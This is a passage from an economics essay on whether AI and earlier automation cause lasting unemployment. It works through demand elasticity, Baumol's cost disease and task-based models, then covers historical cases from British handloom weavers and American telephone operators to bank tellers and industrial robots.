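An industry can permanently lose jobs without reducing total employment, because customers who spend less on its products can spend more on other things. Suppose the industry in the first table has 1,000 workers who each cost $100,000 a year and no other costs, so customers spend $100 million a year on its products. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rise in productivity leaves 894 workers, and customers now spend $89.4 million. If they spend the remaining $10.6 million on restaurant meals and home repairs, and the people who provide these also cost $100,000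 each, the money pays for 106 new jobs and total employment stays at 1,000.

When demand is elastic, jobs move in the opposite direction. With an elasticity of 2, the industry grows to 1,250 workers, but its customers spend $125 million on its products. That leaves them $25 million less for everything else, so other industries lose 250 jobs. Even if Slok is right about lawyers and consultants, their gains could come partly at the expense of other occupations. The Jevons argument is about which industries will have the jobs. To predict total employment, economists also need to know whether spending in the whole economy will rise and how much of it will go to workers.

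The numbers balance exactly because customers spend all the money they save, and all of it goes to workers. If they kept half of the $10.6 million, or spent half on software that takes hardly any workers to produce, there would be about 53 new jobs instead of 106. Central banks can partly offset weak spending by cutting interest rates, but lower rates can't ensure that the money goes to products that people make.

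The sum also does not show who gets the new jobs. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, concludes that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers into disruptive moves to new industries. Speaking beside Amodei, Dimon acknowledged this disruption, saying that capitalist society is "very good at recreating jobs" and that life gets better, though "not always if that town loses a factory".

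### Baumol's cost disease

Much of the money saved through automation tends to go to work that machines do badly. The American economist William Baumol explained why in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in his lifetime. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods, and so do nursing and childcare. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, but it can also keep people employed as productivity rises elsewhere.

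Suppose 50 of an economy's 100 workers make goods and 50 provide care, and each produces one unit. People want a unit of care for every unit of goods. If factory workers become twice as productive and carers do not, about 33 workers will make goods and the other 67 will provide care, and everyone will have a third more of both. If factory workers become ten times as productive as at the start, only 9 will make goods and the other 91 will provide care, so all 100 will still have jobs.

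This only works if people keep buying care as its relative price rises, and if machines remain unable to provide it. Slow productivity growth is also not enough to attract workers. Bessen notes that in nineteenth-century America, productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year in cotton textiles and steel, and by only 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in growing corn, oats and wheat. Slower productivity growth alone would have drawn workers towards farming, but they moved towards the mills and steelworks because demand for cloth and steel was growing so quickly.

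### Tasks that still need a person

Something similar can happen within a job. When software takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for those it can't do, and these can become the bottleneck for the whole job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which every task has to go well. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and to an earlier theory of production that economist Michael Kremer named after the seal.

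Suppose a job has two tasks and the worker has eight hours a day. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the two qualities multiplied together. With four hours on each task, the value is 4 × 4 = 16. If software does one task at the same quality, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and the value doubles to 32. Even if the software's quality is only 3, below the worker's original 4, the value rises to 24.

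When a job's tasks depend on one another, partial automation can raise the worker's pay. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that the usual measures of exposure overstate displacement in these jobs. But a worker who produces twice as much can still lose their job if customers do not want more, so the effect on employment also depends on the elasticity of demand.

Firms also differ in how much of the exposed work they give to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered among steps that people do. One likely reason is that someone has to prepare or check the work at each handover. Complete automation of an occupation has been rare. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

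Jobs with few tasks have less of this protection. Imas is more worried about America's roughly three million truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants are more exposed to current AI. A consultant's job combines at least seven or eight tasks, while a long-haul driver's consists mostly of driving. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains most when that task is the last one left, because it then saves the whole salary.

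A reader of Imas's article concluded from this that workers in jobs with many tasks could become more and more valuable until AI can do nearly everything, and then lose their jobs abruptly. This is plausible under the O-ring model, because firms may adopt several kinds of automation at once even if AI improves gradually. Rising pay or hiring in an occupation exposed to AI is therefore not a reliable sign that the jobs will last.

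Workers who keep their jobs may earn more or less depending on which tasks disappear, according to research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Gans summarises. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay may rise while the number of clerks falls. If it takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while pay falls.

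### When total employment falls

Automation can displace people without making anything much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so" technology. If a system costs 95 cents for every dollar of wages it replaces, only 5 cents is left to pass on to customers. A system that displaced the same workers for 10 cents would leave 90. Customers' complaints that AI has not saved them money suggest that some of its current uses may be so-so.

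For the same reason, AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers should hope AI will be far better than people at the work it takes over. The argument assumes that AI will not replace all human labour. But AI that good at some tasks might soon learn others, and each would displace more workers.

Total employment could also fall if too few new tasks appear, or if machines do the new tasks too. For example, companies that use AI today need people to check its work, but a second AI system could do some of that checking.

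Saturated demand is less of a danger to the whole economy than to one industry, because people who have enough cloth can spend their money on something else. It would reduce total employment if people had enough of everything that other people produce and either saved any further income or spent it on machine-made goods. Total employment could also fall gradually if most of the gains from AI went to wealthy shareholders, who tend to save more of each extra dollar than their employees do. It might also fall because people who can afford to stop working choose to, as Bezos expects.

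Finally, total employment can fall if wages do not adjust. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and AI can do the same work for $12. If the minimum wage is $15, the employer has no reason to keep the clerk. With no minimum wage, the clerk could keep the job by accepting $12, a pay cut of 40 per cent. If the cost of AI then fell to $2, hardly anyone could afford to work for that. Flexible wages can keep people in work but make them poorer. This would not contradict the assurances of Huang, Solomon or Zuckerberg, which do not cover wages.

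## Did earlier technologies cause lasting unemployment?

Historians know of no technology that left a whole country with permanently high unemployment, though people have feared one for centuries. According to Chicago Booth Review, Queen Elizabeth I refused to patent a knitting machine in 1589 because she thought it would turn her subjects into beggars. In 1930 Keynes gave the fear its modern name, technological unemployment, which means job loss that occurs because machines replace labour faster than new uses for labour appear. Executives who say that work has always come back are right so far. But wages have sometimes taken longer than a working life to catch up, and the recoveries also depended on schools, public spending and wars.

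### Engels' pause

British industrialisation is the usual example of technology that made a country richer long before it did much for its workers. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. By his figures, real wages grew faster than output per worker between 1840 and 1900, by 123 per cent against 90 per cent.

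Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and therefore profitable. The rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Factory owners saved much of their profit and invested it in more machinery. It took decades of investment before workers had enough capital to work with for wages to grow as fast as output. In this account, both the pause in wage growth and its end were part of how the economy grew.

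Wages stalled, but there was plenty of work. The number of Britons with jobs rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment generally stayed modest, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). The population also roughly tripled over that century, so job growth did little more than keep up with it.

Historians have since questioned both of Allen's figures. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) found that Allen's method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 per cent, not 46. Estimates of wage growth vary far more. Allen's 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein, and Gregory Clark's estimate is almost four times as high. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) uses the pay of people hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year the day labourers in other studies worked.

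| Britain, 1780–1840 | Change |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen published it | +46% |
| Output per worker, with Crafts's correction | +39% |
| Output per worker, newer data | +38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | +12% |
| Real wages, using Allen's own index of living costs | +18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% |
| Real wages, Clark | +47% |

The pause disappears with Clark's figure and nearly disappears with Humphries and Weisdorf's. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either, and bases his case on Allen's lower wage figures.

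To find out whether employers were taking more of what workers produced, Crafts divides wages by the price of British output, not by the price of what workers bought. Suppose a weaver makes ten yards of cloth a week and earns the value of six. If the price of cloth halves while the price of bread stays the same, the weaver still earns the value of six yards, so the employer's share has not grown, but the wage buys half as much bread. Measured against output prices, wages were 65 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1780, while output per worker was 54 per cent higher.

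Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860, but Crafts estimates that it rose to 60 per cent. Profits still grew as a share of the economy, with most of the gain coming from landowners' rents.

If employers were not taking a larger share, something else kept workers poor. The Economist blames "politicians, not machines", citing war and high tariffs on imported grain, which made food expensive. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) instead attributes the stagnant wages to rapid population growth. Crafts calculates that before industrialisation, population growth as fast as that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Real wages rose by 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820, so machines may have prevented a steep fall.

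Allen knew of the explanation based on war and tariffs but set it aside because his model reproduces the pause without either. That is weaker support than it sounds, since he fitted the model to the same history. But The Economist's verdict is also too simple. One reason a British wage bought so little food was that machines had made cotton cloth, the main export, so cheap. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports fell by 44 per cent relative to the price of imports. Foreign customers thus received part of the gain from mechanisation.

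Crafts is more convincing about employers' share, but his figures show that workers' purchasing power grew by only about 0.2 per cent a year in the 50 years to 1820. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), by Acemoglu and Johnson, quotes other economic historians who note that, by many estimates, wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to reflect the higher productivity.

The revision also makes Britain a less useful precedent for the executives' assurances. If wages grew slowly because productivity grew slowly, the country was not adjusting to rapid change. By 1830 all the steam engines in Britain together had about as much power as 1,000 modern cars, The Economist reports, and the mix of occupations changed little until the 1850s. Crafts advises economists who want a historical case of rapid labour-saving technology to look elsewhere.

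A Financial Times columnist doubts, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, that either side can learn much from these averages. The data are patchy, Britain then had no modern welfare state, and national totals hide the people who lost their work, such as hand-spinners.

### A century of farm mechanisation

Historians have much better figures for the decline of American farming. About 41 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, 16 per cent in 1945, 4 per cent in 1970 and 2 per cent in 2000, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers, cited in QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). Unemployment averaged 4 per cent in 2000, so people who would once have farmed had found other work.

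Figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show the later part of this change. Farm employment fell from 6.5 million in 1952 to 3.5 million in 1970. Over the same years, employment outside farming grew by 21 million, or about seven jobs for every farm job lost. The median American family's income also roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, after inflation.

Many farm workers moved to cities. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970, many of them from cotton farms, and found jobs in the factories, railways and households of the North and West. Others farmed until they retired, and their children never took up farming. These children had more schooling than their parents. The share of American 18-year-olds who finished high school rose from about 9 per cent in 1910 to about half in 1940, because towns and states had built and paid for the schools. This schooling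 prepared them for the growing number of office jobs.

When an occupation shrinks slowly, much of the decline can come from workers retiring and young people choosing other work. Between 1952 and 1970, farm employment fell by about 3.4 per cent a year. If farmers' careers last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, 2.5 per cent of them retire each year. If no young people had replaced them, retirement alone would have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the decline. In practice, some young people did start farming and many older workers had to leave. If an occupation lost a tenth of its jobs each year, retirement would cover only a quarter of the loss.

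Earlier technologies generally spread slowly. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) write that steam power and electricity disrupted American work "over decades". They think AI could prove as important, but that it is too early to judge its full effect. Inventors had built a recognisably modern tractor by the start of the twentieth century, but the farm workforce took generations to shrink.

During the Depression, unemployment stayed above 14 per cent in every year from 1931 to 1940. Farm families had few jobs to move to, and some city workers went back to the land. Most economists blame the Depression on failing banks and collapsing demand, not on tractors, but it shows that displaced workers need an economy that is hiring. The hiring came with the Second World War, and by 1944 unemployment was close to 1 per cent.

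### The automation scare of 1955–66

American business leaders gave much the same assurances about automation in the 1950s as they give about AI today. "Automation" was then a fairly new word for machines that controlled other machines, such as the equipment that moved engine blocks through a Ford plant without workers handling them. In 1954 the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, published a pamphlet promising that automation would carry "the magic carpet of our free economy" to undreamed-of horizons.

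A congressional subcommittee held hearings on automation in October 1955. Executives including Ralph Cordiner, president of General Electric, testified that automation would create jobs and that the country needed it because demand for goods would grow faster than the workforce. Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, said he welcomed the machines but expected unemployment unless workers' purchasing power grew as fast as output. He wanted guaranteed annual wages and, in time, a shorter working week. James Mitchell, the labour secretary, foresaw no overwhelming difficulties, and the subcommittee proposed no major legislation.

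For several years the executives seemed to have been wrong. Unemployment averaged 4.4 per cent in 1955, 6.8 per cent in 1958 and 6.7 per cent in 1961, after two recessions, and the employment rate fell from 56.7 to 55.4 per cent. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy called maintaining full employment in a time of automation "the major domestic challenge, really, of the 1960s" (The Washington Times, 2026).

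John Snyder, president of U.S. Industries, gave the bluntest warning from business when he told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that automation was eliminating more than 40,000 jobs a week. He also called it a myth that building and maintaining the machines would create enough work for the people they displaced, or that retraining would take care of the rest. Snyder's company made automation equipment, so he had a reason to play down job losses. He had also set up a foundation with the machinists' union to help displaced workers, and his company paid into it for the machines it sold, which suggests that he believed his warning.

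In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and income. They predicted that machines would soon produce almost without limit and need ever fewer workers, and they wanted the state to guarantee everyone an income whether or not they worked.

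Congress responded that summer by creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. The commission concluded in February 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work. It attributed the high unemployment of the previous decade to total spending that had risen too slowly to employ a growing and more productive workforce. It still thought displaced workers could need help, and recommended that the government act as employer of last resort.

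Unemployment had fallen to an average of 3.8 per cent in 1966, and it reached 3.5 per cent in 1969. Real hourly pay rose by nearly a fifth over the 1960s.

| Who | Claim | Judged in 1961 | Judged in 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders, 1955 | Automation will create jobs | Looked wrong | Right about the total |
| Cordiner, 1955 | Demand for goods will outgrow the workforce | Looked wrong | Right only after 1965 |
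| Reuther, 1955 | Unemployment will rise unless purchasing power keeps up | Looked right | Right; jobs returned when spending rose |
| Snyder, 1963 | Automation ends over 40,000 jobs a week | – | Possible as gross job loss; no net loss |
| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | Paid work is running out | – | Wrong |
| National commission, 1966 | Weak spending, not technology, caused the unemployment | – | Right, though it knew most of the outcome |

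Snyder's number shows why gross and net job losses are easy to confuse. If automation had ended 40,000 jobs a week from 1963 to 1969, it would have eliminated about 12.5 million. Employment rose by 10.1 million over those six years, so the economy would have had to create about 22.6 million jobs. That is possible in an economy where people change jobs constantly, and nobody measured how many of the lost jobs automation had ended. Snyder's number may therefore have been right about the losses but a poor guide to total employment.

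Government policy contributed a good deal to the fall in unemployment after 1961. Congress cut taxes in 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War rose from 1965. The armed forces also grew by about 800,000 people, who are not counted in civilian employment statistics. If all of them had been unemployed civilians instead, unemployment in 1969 would have been about 4.5 per cent rather than 3.5. That is still far below the 1961 rate, so the growth of the armed forces explains only a small part of the recovery. Tax cuts and military orders explain more, but economists can't say exactly how much.

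The Economist reports that at times in the mid-twentieth century, employment was shifting between industries or occupations more than twice as fast as it is now, yet wages rose and most people found work. This is the period's most encouraging evidence for executives' assurances about AI.

Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction about machines was badly wrong, but he was right about jobs. He argued at the time that automation was compatible with full employment and that people worrying about it should save their worry for real problems. Hinton's forecast about radiology was roughly the reverse, more accurate about the technology than about employment.

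### New kinds of work

If old jobs kept disappearing and employment kept growing, people must have been doing new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, a study of American work from 1940 to 2018, the economists David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured how much of the work was new. They compared the lists of job titles that the Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers to find when each title first appeared. According to the IWB Blog, about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 were in occupations introduced since 1940.

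AEI's *The End of Work* also credits Goldman Sachs with the inference that new occupations account for more than 85 per cent of net job growth since 1940. The figure can be derived from the growth in the number of US workers, from about 47.5 million in 1940 to 156 million in 2018. If 60 per cent of workers in 2018, or about 93 million, were in new occupations, they account for 86 per cent of the increase of 108 million. The remaining 62 million were in occupations that already existed in 1940, so employment in those occupations had grown too, though much more slowly than the population.

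The 60 per cent figure shows what work people ended up doing, not what they would have done otherwise. Without the new occupations, some of them would have worked in old ones, perhaps for lower pay. A new job title can also describe familiar work done with new tools. And some of the new work came from higher incomes, longer lives or new laws rather than technology, though the census may list the resulting specialist jobs as new occupations too.

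The kind of new work has also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factory, office and other middle-wage jobs. Since then it has been mostly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, and to a lesser extent in low-paid services such as home care. A factory worker who lost a job in 1960 could often find a new kind of job that needed similar schooling, but a clerk who loses one today may find that the new jobs require a degree or pay much less.

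Autor and his colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of jobs to see whether automation was outpacing the creation of new work. They counted an invention as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers in an occupation did, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. Augmentation was likely to make the workers more useful or give them new things to do. Automation reduced demand for the occupations it affected, and augmentation raised it. Since about 1980, the negative effect of automation on demand has grown stronger, while the positive effect of augmentation has not.

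This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that displacement has sped up and the creation of new tasks has slowed. Neither result means that total employment has fallen, because higher incomes also create jobs in occupations that don't resemble any patent. But anyone who projects the record of 1940 to 1980 into the future is relying on a balance between displacement and new tasks that had already worsened before generative AI arrived.

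### Solomon's 145 per cent

Solomon's claim that US civilian employment has grown by 145 per cent since 1962 is accurate, but most of the increase came from population growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 66.7 million employed people in 1962, so a 145 per cent increase gives about 163 million in 2026. The employment rate was 59.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which implies a population aged 16 and over of about 276 million.

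| | 1962 | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians aged 16 and over | 120 million | 213 million | About 276 million |
| People in work | 67 million | 137 million | About 163 million |
| Employment rate | 55.5% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| Women's employment rate | 35.6% | 57.5% | 55.2% (2024) |
| Men's employment rate | About 78% | About 72% | 64.5% |

If the employment rate had stayed at its 1962 level, population growth would have raised employment by about 129 per cent, to 153 million. Only about 10 million of the 97 million additional jobs exist because a larger share of people work.

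Even that rise depended on women, whose employment rate went from 35.6 per cent in 1962 to 55.2 per cent in 2024, according to the OECD's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2025). Men's employment rate fell from about 78 per cent in 1962, as implied by the overall and female rates, to 64.5 per cent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment-Population Ratio* (2026). Much of this fall occurred because men now spend longer in education and retirement. But the rate also fell among men aged 25 to 54, from about 93 per cent to about 86. Economists disagree about how much automation contributed to this, alongside imports, disability and other causes.

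The entry of women into paid work partly supports Solomon. Tens of millions more people wanted jobs and got them, which could not have happened if the amount of work were fixed. But some of this was work that women had already been doing unpaid, such as cooking and looking after children, which families now pay others to do. The number of paid jobs therefore grew more than the total amount of work did.

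Solomon's choice of starting year also matters. From 2000 to 2026, employment grew by about 19 per cent and the population by about 30 per cent. Employment grew more slowly mainly because the large generation born after the Second World War has been retiring. Neither this gap nor the 145 per cent figure shows whether technology caused unemployment. Solomon should have used the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54, which rose from about two-thirds in 1962 to about four-fifths by 2000 and has been close to that level in recent years. After six decades of computers and industrial robots, a larger share of Americans of prime working age have jobs, but that share stopped growing a quarter of a century ago.

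### How much the recoveries prove

The Washington Times article presents Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment as one of the "grim predictions" that history refutes. History can provide evidence against a forecast for 2030, but it can't refute one. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many separate cases there are.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that employment will recover from AI. If an event has happened every time in *n* similar trials, and we knew nothing about its likelihood beforehand, the chance that it will happen again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Counting British industrialisation, American farming and the postwar factories as three trials makes the chance 4 in 5. Counting 20 waves of technology makes it 21 in 22, or about 95 per cent. But the cases overlap. American farms lost nearly half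 their jobs between 1955 and 1969, while factories were automating, and people leaving both found work in the same boom. If all of industrial history counts as one trial, the chance is 2 in 3.

These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since the rule assumes that AI resembles the earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute. But they do show that "it has always happened before" is a weaker argument when there are only a few earlier cases.

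Nobody knows what employment would have been without the machines. An employment rate of 58 per cent in 1969 would be consistent with automation having added two percentage points or taken two away. Economists try to estimate such effects by comparing regions or industries that adopted a technology at different speeds. But if machines in Detroit make cars cheaper and a family in Texas spends the money it saves in restaurants, the comparison will include the jobs lost in Detroit and may miss the jobs added in Texas. The number of jobs grew after each wave of automation, but so did the population. Nobody has measured enough to support the QOSHE article's headline that every wave created more jobs than it destroyed.

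As machines took over more of the work, people also shared out the rest differently. American factory workers worked nearly 60 hours a week in 1900 and about 40 by the 1950s, after decades of union pressure and a 1938 federal law that made overtime expensive. In 1900, almost a fifth of children aged 10 to 15 and about two-thirds of men over 65 had jobs. By 2000, few children and fewer than a fifth of men over 65 did. In Britain, Parliament limited the hours of women and children in textile mills, and millions of people emigrated.

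The employment rate counts someone who works 40 hours a week the same as someone who works 60, so it doesn't show how much less of their lives people now spend at work. That doesn't mean a 60-hour week would have left a third of today's workers without a job, since people who worked longer would also have earned and spent more. Most people welcomed working less, because hourly pay rose fast enough for them to earn more in less time, and public pensions supported many of those who stopped working.

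## What happened to the workers whose jobs were automated?

Experienced workers who lose a job suddenly usually earn much less for years afterwards, according to research that followed individual workers, occupations and towns. When an occupation shrinks slowly, the average loss is far smaller, and young people looking for their first job may bear more of it. National employment figures don't show what happened to the people whose jobs were automated.

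### Handloom weavers in Britain

Britain's cotton weavers benefited from spinning machines before power looms harmed them. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Yarn became cheap, but nobody had a workable machine for weaving it, so manufacturers paid people well to weave by hand at home. By the early nineteenth century, one British man in ten wove cotton, for two or three times a labourer's pay (Allen 2016, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*).

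Even in those good years, the spinning machines did lasting harm outside the cotton districts. Families in those districts could replace a spinner's income by taking up weaving. But in Cotswold villages, women had spun wool for the blanket makers of Witney, and the writer William Cobbett found in the 1820s that this work had gone. Allen thinks the loss of wives' spinning income explains much of the poverty of farm labourers' families, which people at the time blamed on high birth rates.

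Then came the power loom. The table uses the estimates collected in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. A pound was worth 240 pence.

| | Handloom weavers | Power looms | A handloom weaver's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hardly any | 240 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 99 pence |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | About 100,000 | 75 pence |

Weavers became poorer even while their numbers made the trade look healthy. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought an average of 281 pounds of basic food around 1800 and only 103 pounds around 1820. Weavers had worked about four days a week in the best years, but many people believed that by the 1830s they were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

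The power loom can't explain all of the early fall in earnings. By 1820 it wove about as fast as a good hand weaver, though for 12 to 14 hours a day. On Allen's figures, 14,150 looms working six days a week could have produced only about a tenth as much cloth as 240,000 good hand weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of hand weavers had grown by almost a third since 1806, so they were also competing with one another. Power looms did far more damage later. By 1836 they were about 50% faster than a good hand weaver, and one operator with an assistant could run two.

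Few handloom weavers left the trade while their pay was collapsing. The historian David Landes attributed this to obstinacy, since men who worked at home disliked factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to the lack of other jobs. In 1820 cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and no other industry was booming. The number of handloom weavers fell steeply only from the later 1830s. About 43,000 remained in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860, by the statistician George Wood's count.

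The weavers never recovered their earlier position. Around 1770 they earned about as much as building labourers, but by the mid-nineteenth century the labourers earned three to four times as much.

Allen also argues that the weavers' high pay helped bring about the power loom that ruined them. The first commercially successful power loom, from 1803, worked at little more than half the speed of a good hand weaver, and it could cover its costs only because hand weavers were so expensive. Allen calculates that if they had earned a labourer's wage, the power loom would have had to be nearly twice as fast to be worth installing, a speed it did not reach until 1822.

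### American telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1917 the telephone company AT&T, soon to be the country's largest employer, began encouraging its local companies to install machinery that let customers dial for themselves. An exchange took two or three years to prepare, then switched to dialing within a few minutes.

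*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares about 2,800 American cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dialling by 1940. Similar places often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. What happened to young women in Lowell therefore gives some idea of what would have happened to those in Lawrence without the machines.

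Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that when a city switched to automatic dialling, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. But young women who reached working age later were about as likely to have a job as those in cities that had not switched. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well as being an operator. Others, especially those under 21, worked in restaurants for lower pay.

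The evidence that these later cohorts escaped unharmed is weaker than it sounds. Their employment rate rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of more than 0.8 points either way. The operator jobs that disappeared had employed 0.66 per cent of all young women in these cities. It is therefore possible, though not likely, that each lost job left one fewer young woman in work. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear fall in young women's wages, but could not rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

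A reanalysis, *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026), also reduced the estimated fall in operator jobs by about a quarter. Growing cities were hiring more operators before they switched. Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for each city's population in the same year as the outcome, which partly hid this trend, so the reanalysis used population in 1910 instead. Operator jobs still fell sharply. The reanalysis did not cover young women's overall employment, for which Feigenbaum and Gross made a similar adjustment.

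The women who were already operators fared worse. They are hard to trace because most women changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to find about 27,000 operators in the next census, ten years later. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, both in cities that automated and in cities that did not.

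Operators whose city had switched to the new machines were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators a decade later than operators in cities that had not. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less. That figure is based on the typical pay of each occupation, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940, so it leaves out any pay cut a woman took without moving to a lower-paid occupation.

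For a government survey at the time, officials interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the switch, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found other work, and 27 had done neither. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a while and now earned less. The telephone companies had even asked local businesses to help find work for the women.

Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for the labor of young women whom the telephone companies no longer hired. This is an example of the reinstatement effect, but young women's employment recovered less well in cities that relied on manufacturing and during the Depression.

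### Bank tellers and cash machines

People who expect AI to create jobs often cite the cash machine. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, by the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and others have argued that cash machines led to more jobs for bank tellers. The number of American tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, while cash machines spread across the country.

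Bessen's explanation is that the machines made branches cheaper to run. In a passage quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, he says the average urban branch had needed about 21 tellers and could now manage with 13. In this example of the productivity effect, banks opened more branches to win customers, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's services. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), on the blog Conversable Economist, gives a more modest summary, that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly.

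The popular version leaves out how many new branches this required. If each branch needs 13 tellers instead of 21, banks must open 62 per cent more branches to employ as many tellers as before. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen reports that the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent between 1988 and 2004. That increase would still have left about a tenth fewer tellers in urban branches in total. Branches outside cities and other causes must account for the rest of the national figure.

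One of those causes was deregulation, which Bessen mentions but many who retell the story do not. For decades, state and federal laws had restricted where banks could open branches, and legislators relaxed them from the 1970s to the 1990s. Mergers, by contrast, reduced the number of branches. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1999), the number of bank branches rose by 15 per cent nationally between 1991 and 1997 but fell by 15 per cent in California, where banks were merging and replacing branches with automated services. Californians had cash machines too, so the machines alone did not determine whether the number of branches grew.

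The growth in teller jobs also depends on the starting date. Cash machines were rare in 1970, so part of the doubling since then happened before they could have caused it. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), David Autor starts in 1980 and finds that the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 to 550,000 by 2010. Total US employment grew by about 40 per cent over the same period, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

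The number of tellers then fell. Vanguard's chief economist, writing in Fortune (2026), dates the change to about 2010, when customers began to bank on their phones. Cash machines took over one of the tasks in a branch, but mobile banking removed most of the reasons to visit one. In 2007, 36 per cent of customers said branches were their main way of banking, and by 2025 only 9 per cent did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 13 per cent of teller jobs, or 44,700, to disappear between 2025 and 2035. Those figures imply that there were about 344,000 tellers in 2025, roughly 40 per cent fewer than in 2010.

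As in textiles, employment was stable or rising for decades before it fell, so the earlier trend did little to predict the decline. Similarly, one form of AI may help an occupation and a later form may shrink it.

The counts also don't show what happened to individual tellers, though they suggest that banks don't need to lay off many. The bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year for tellers even as the occupation shrinks, because many tellers retire or leave for other jobs. Banks could achieve the whole projected decline by leaving one in seven vacancies unfilled.

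### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

The best recent evidence on automation comes from industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and assemble goods in factories. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and followed them from 1990 to 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its initial mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. They used European figures because American firms might have bought robots for reasons that also affected local jobs, such as rising demand for their products.

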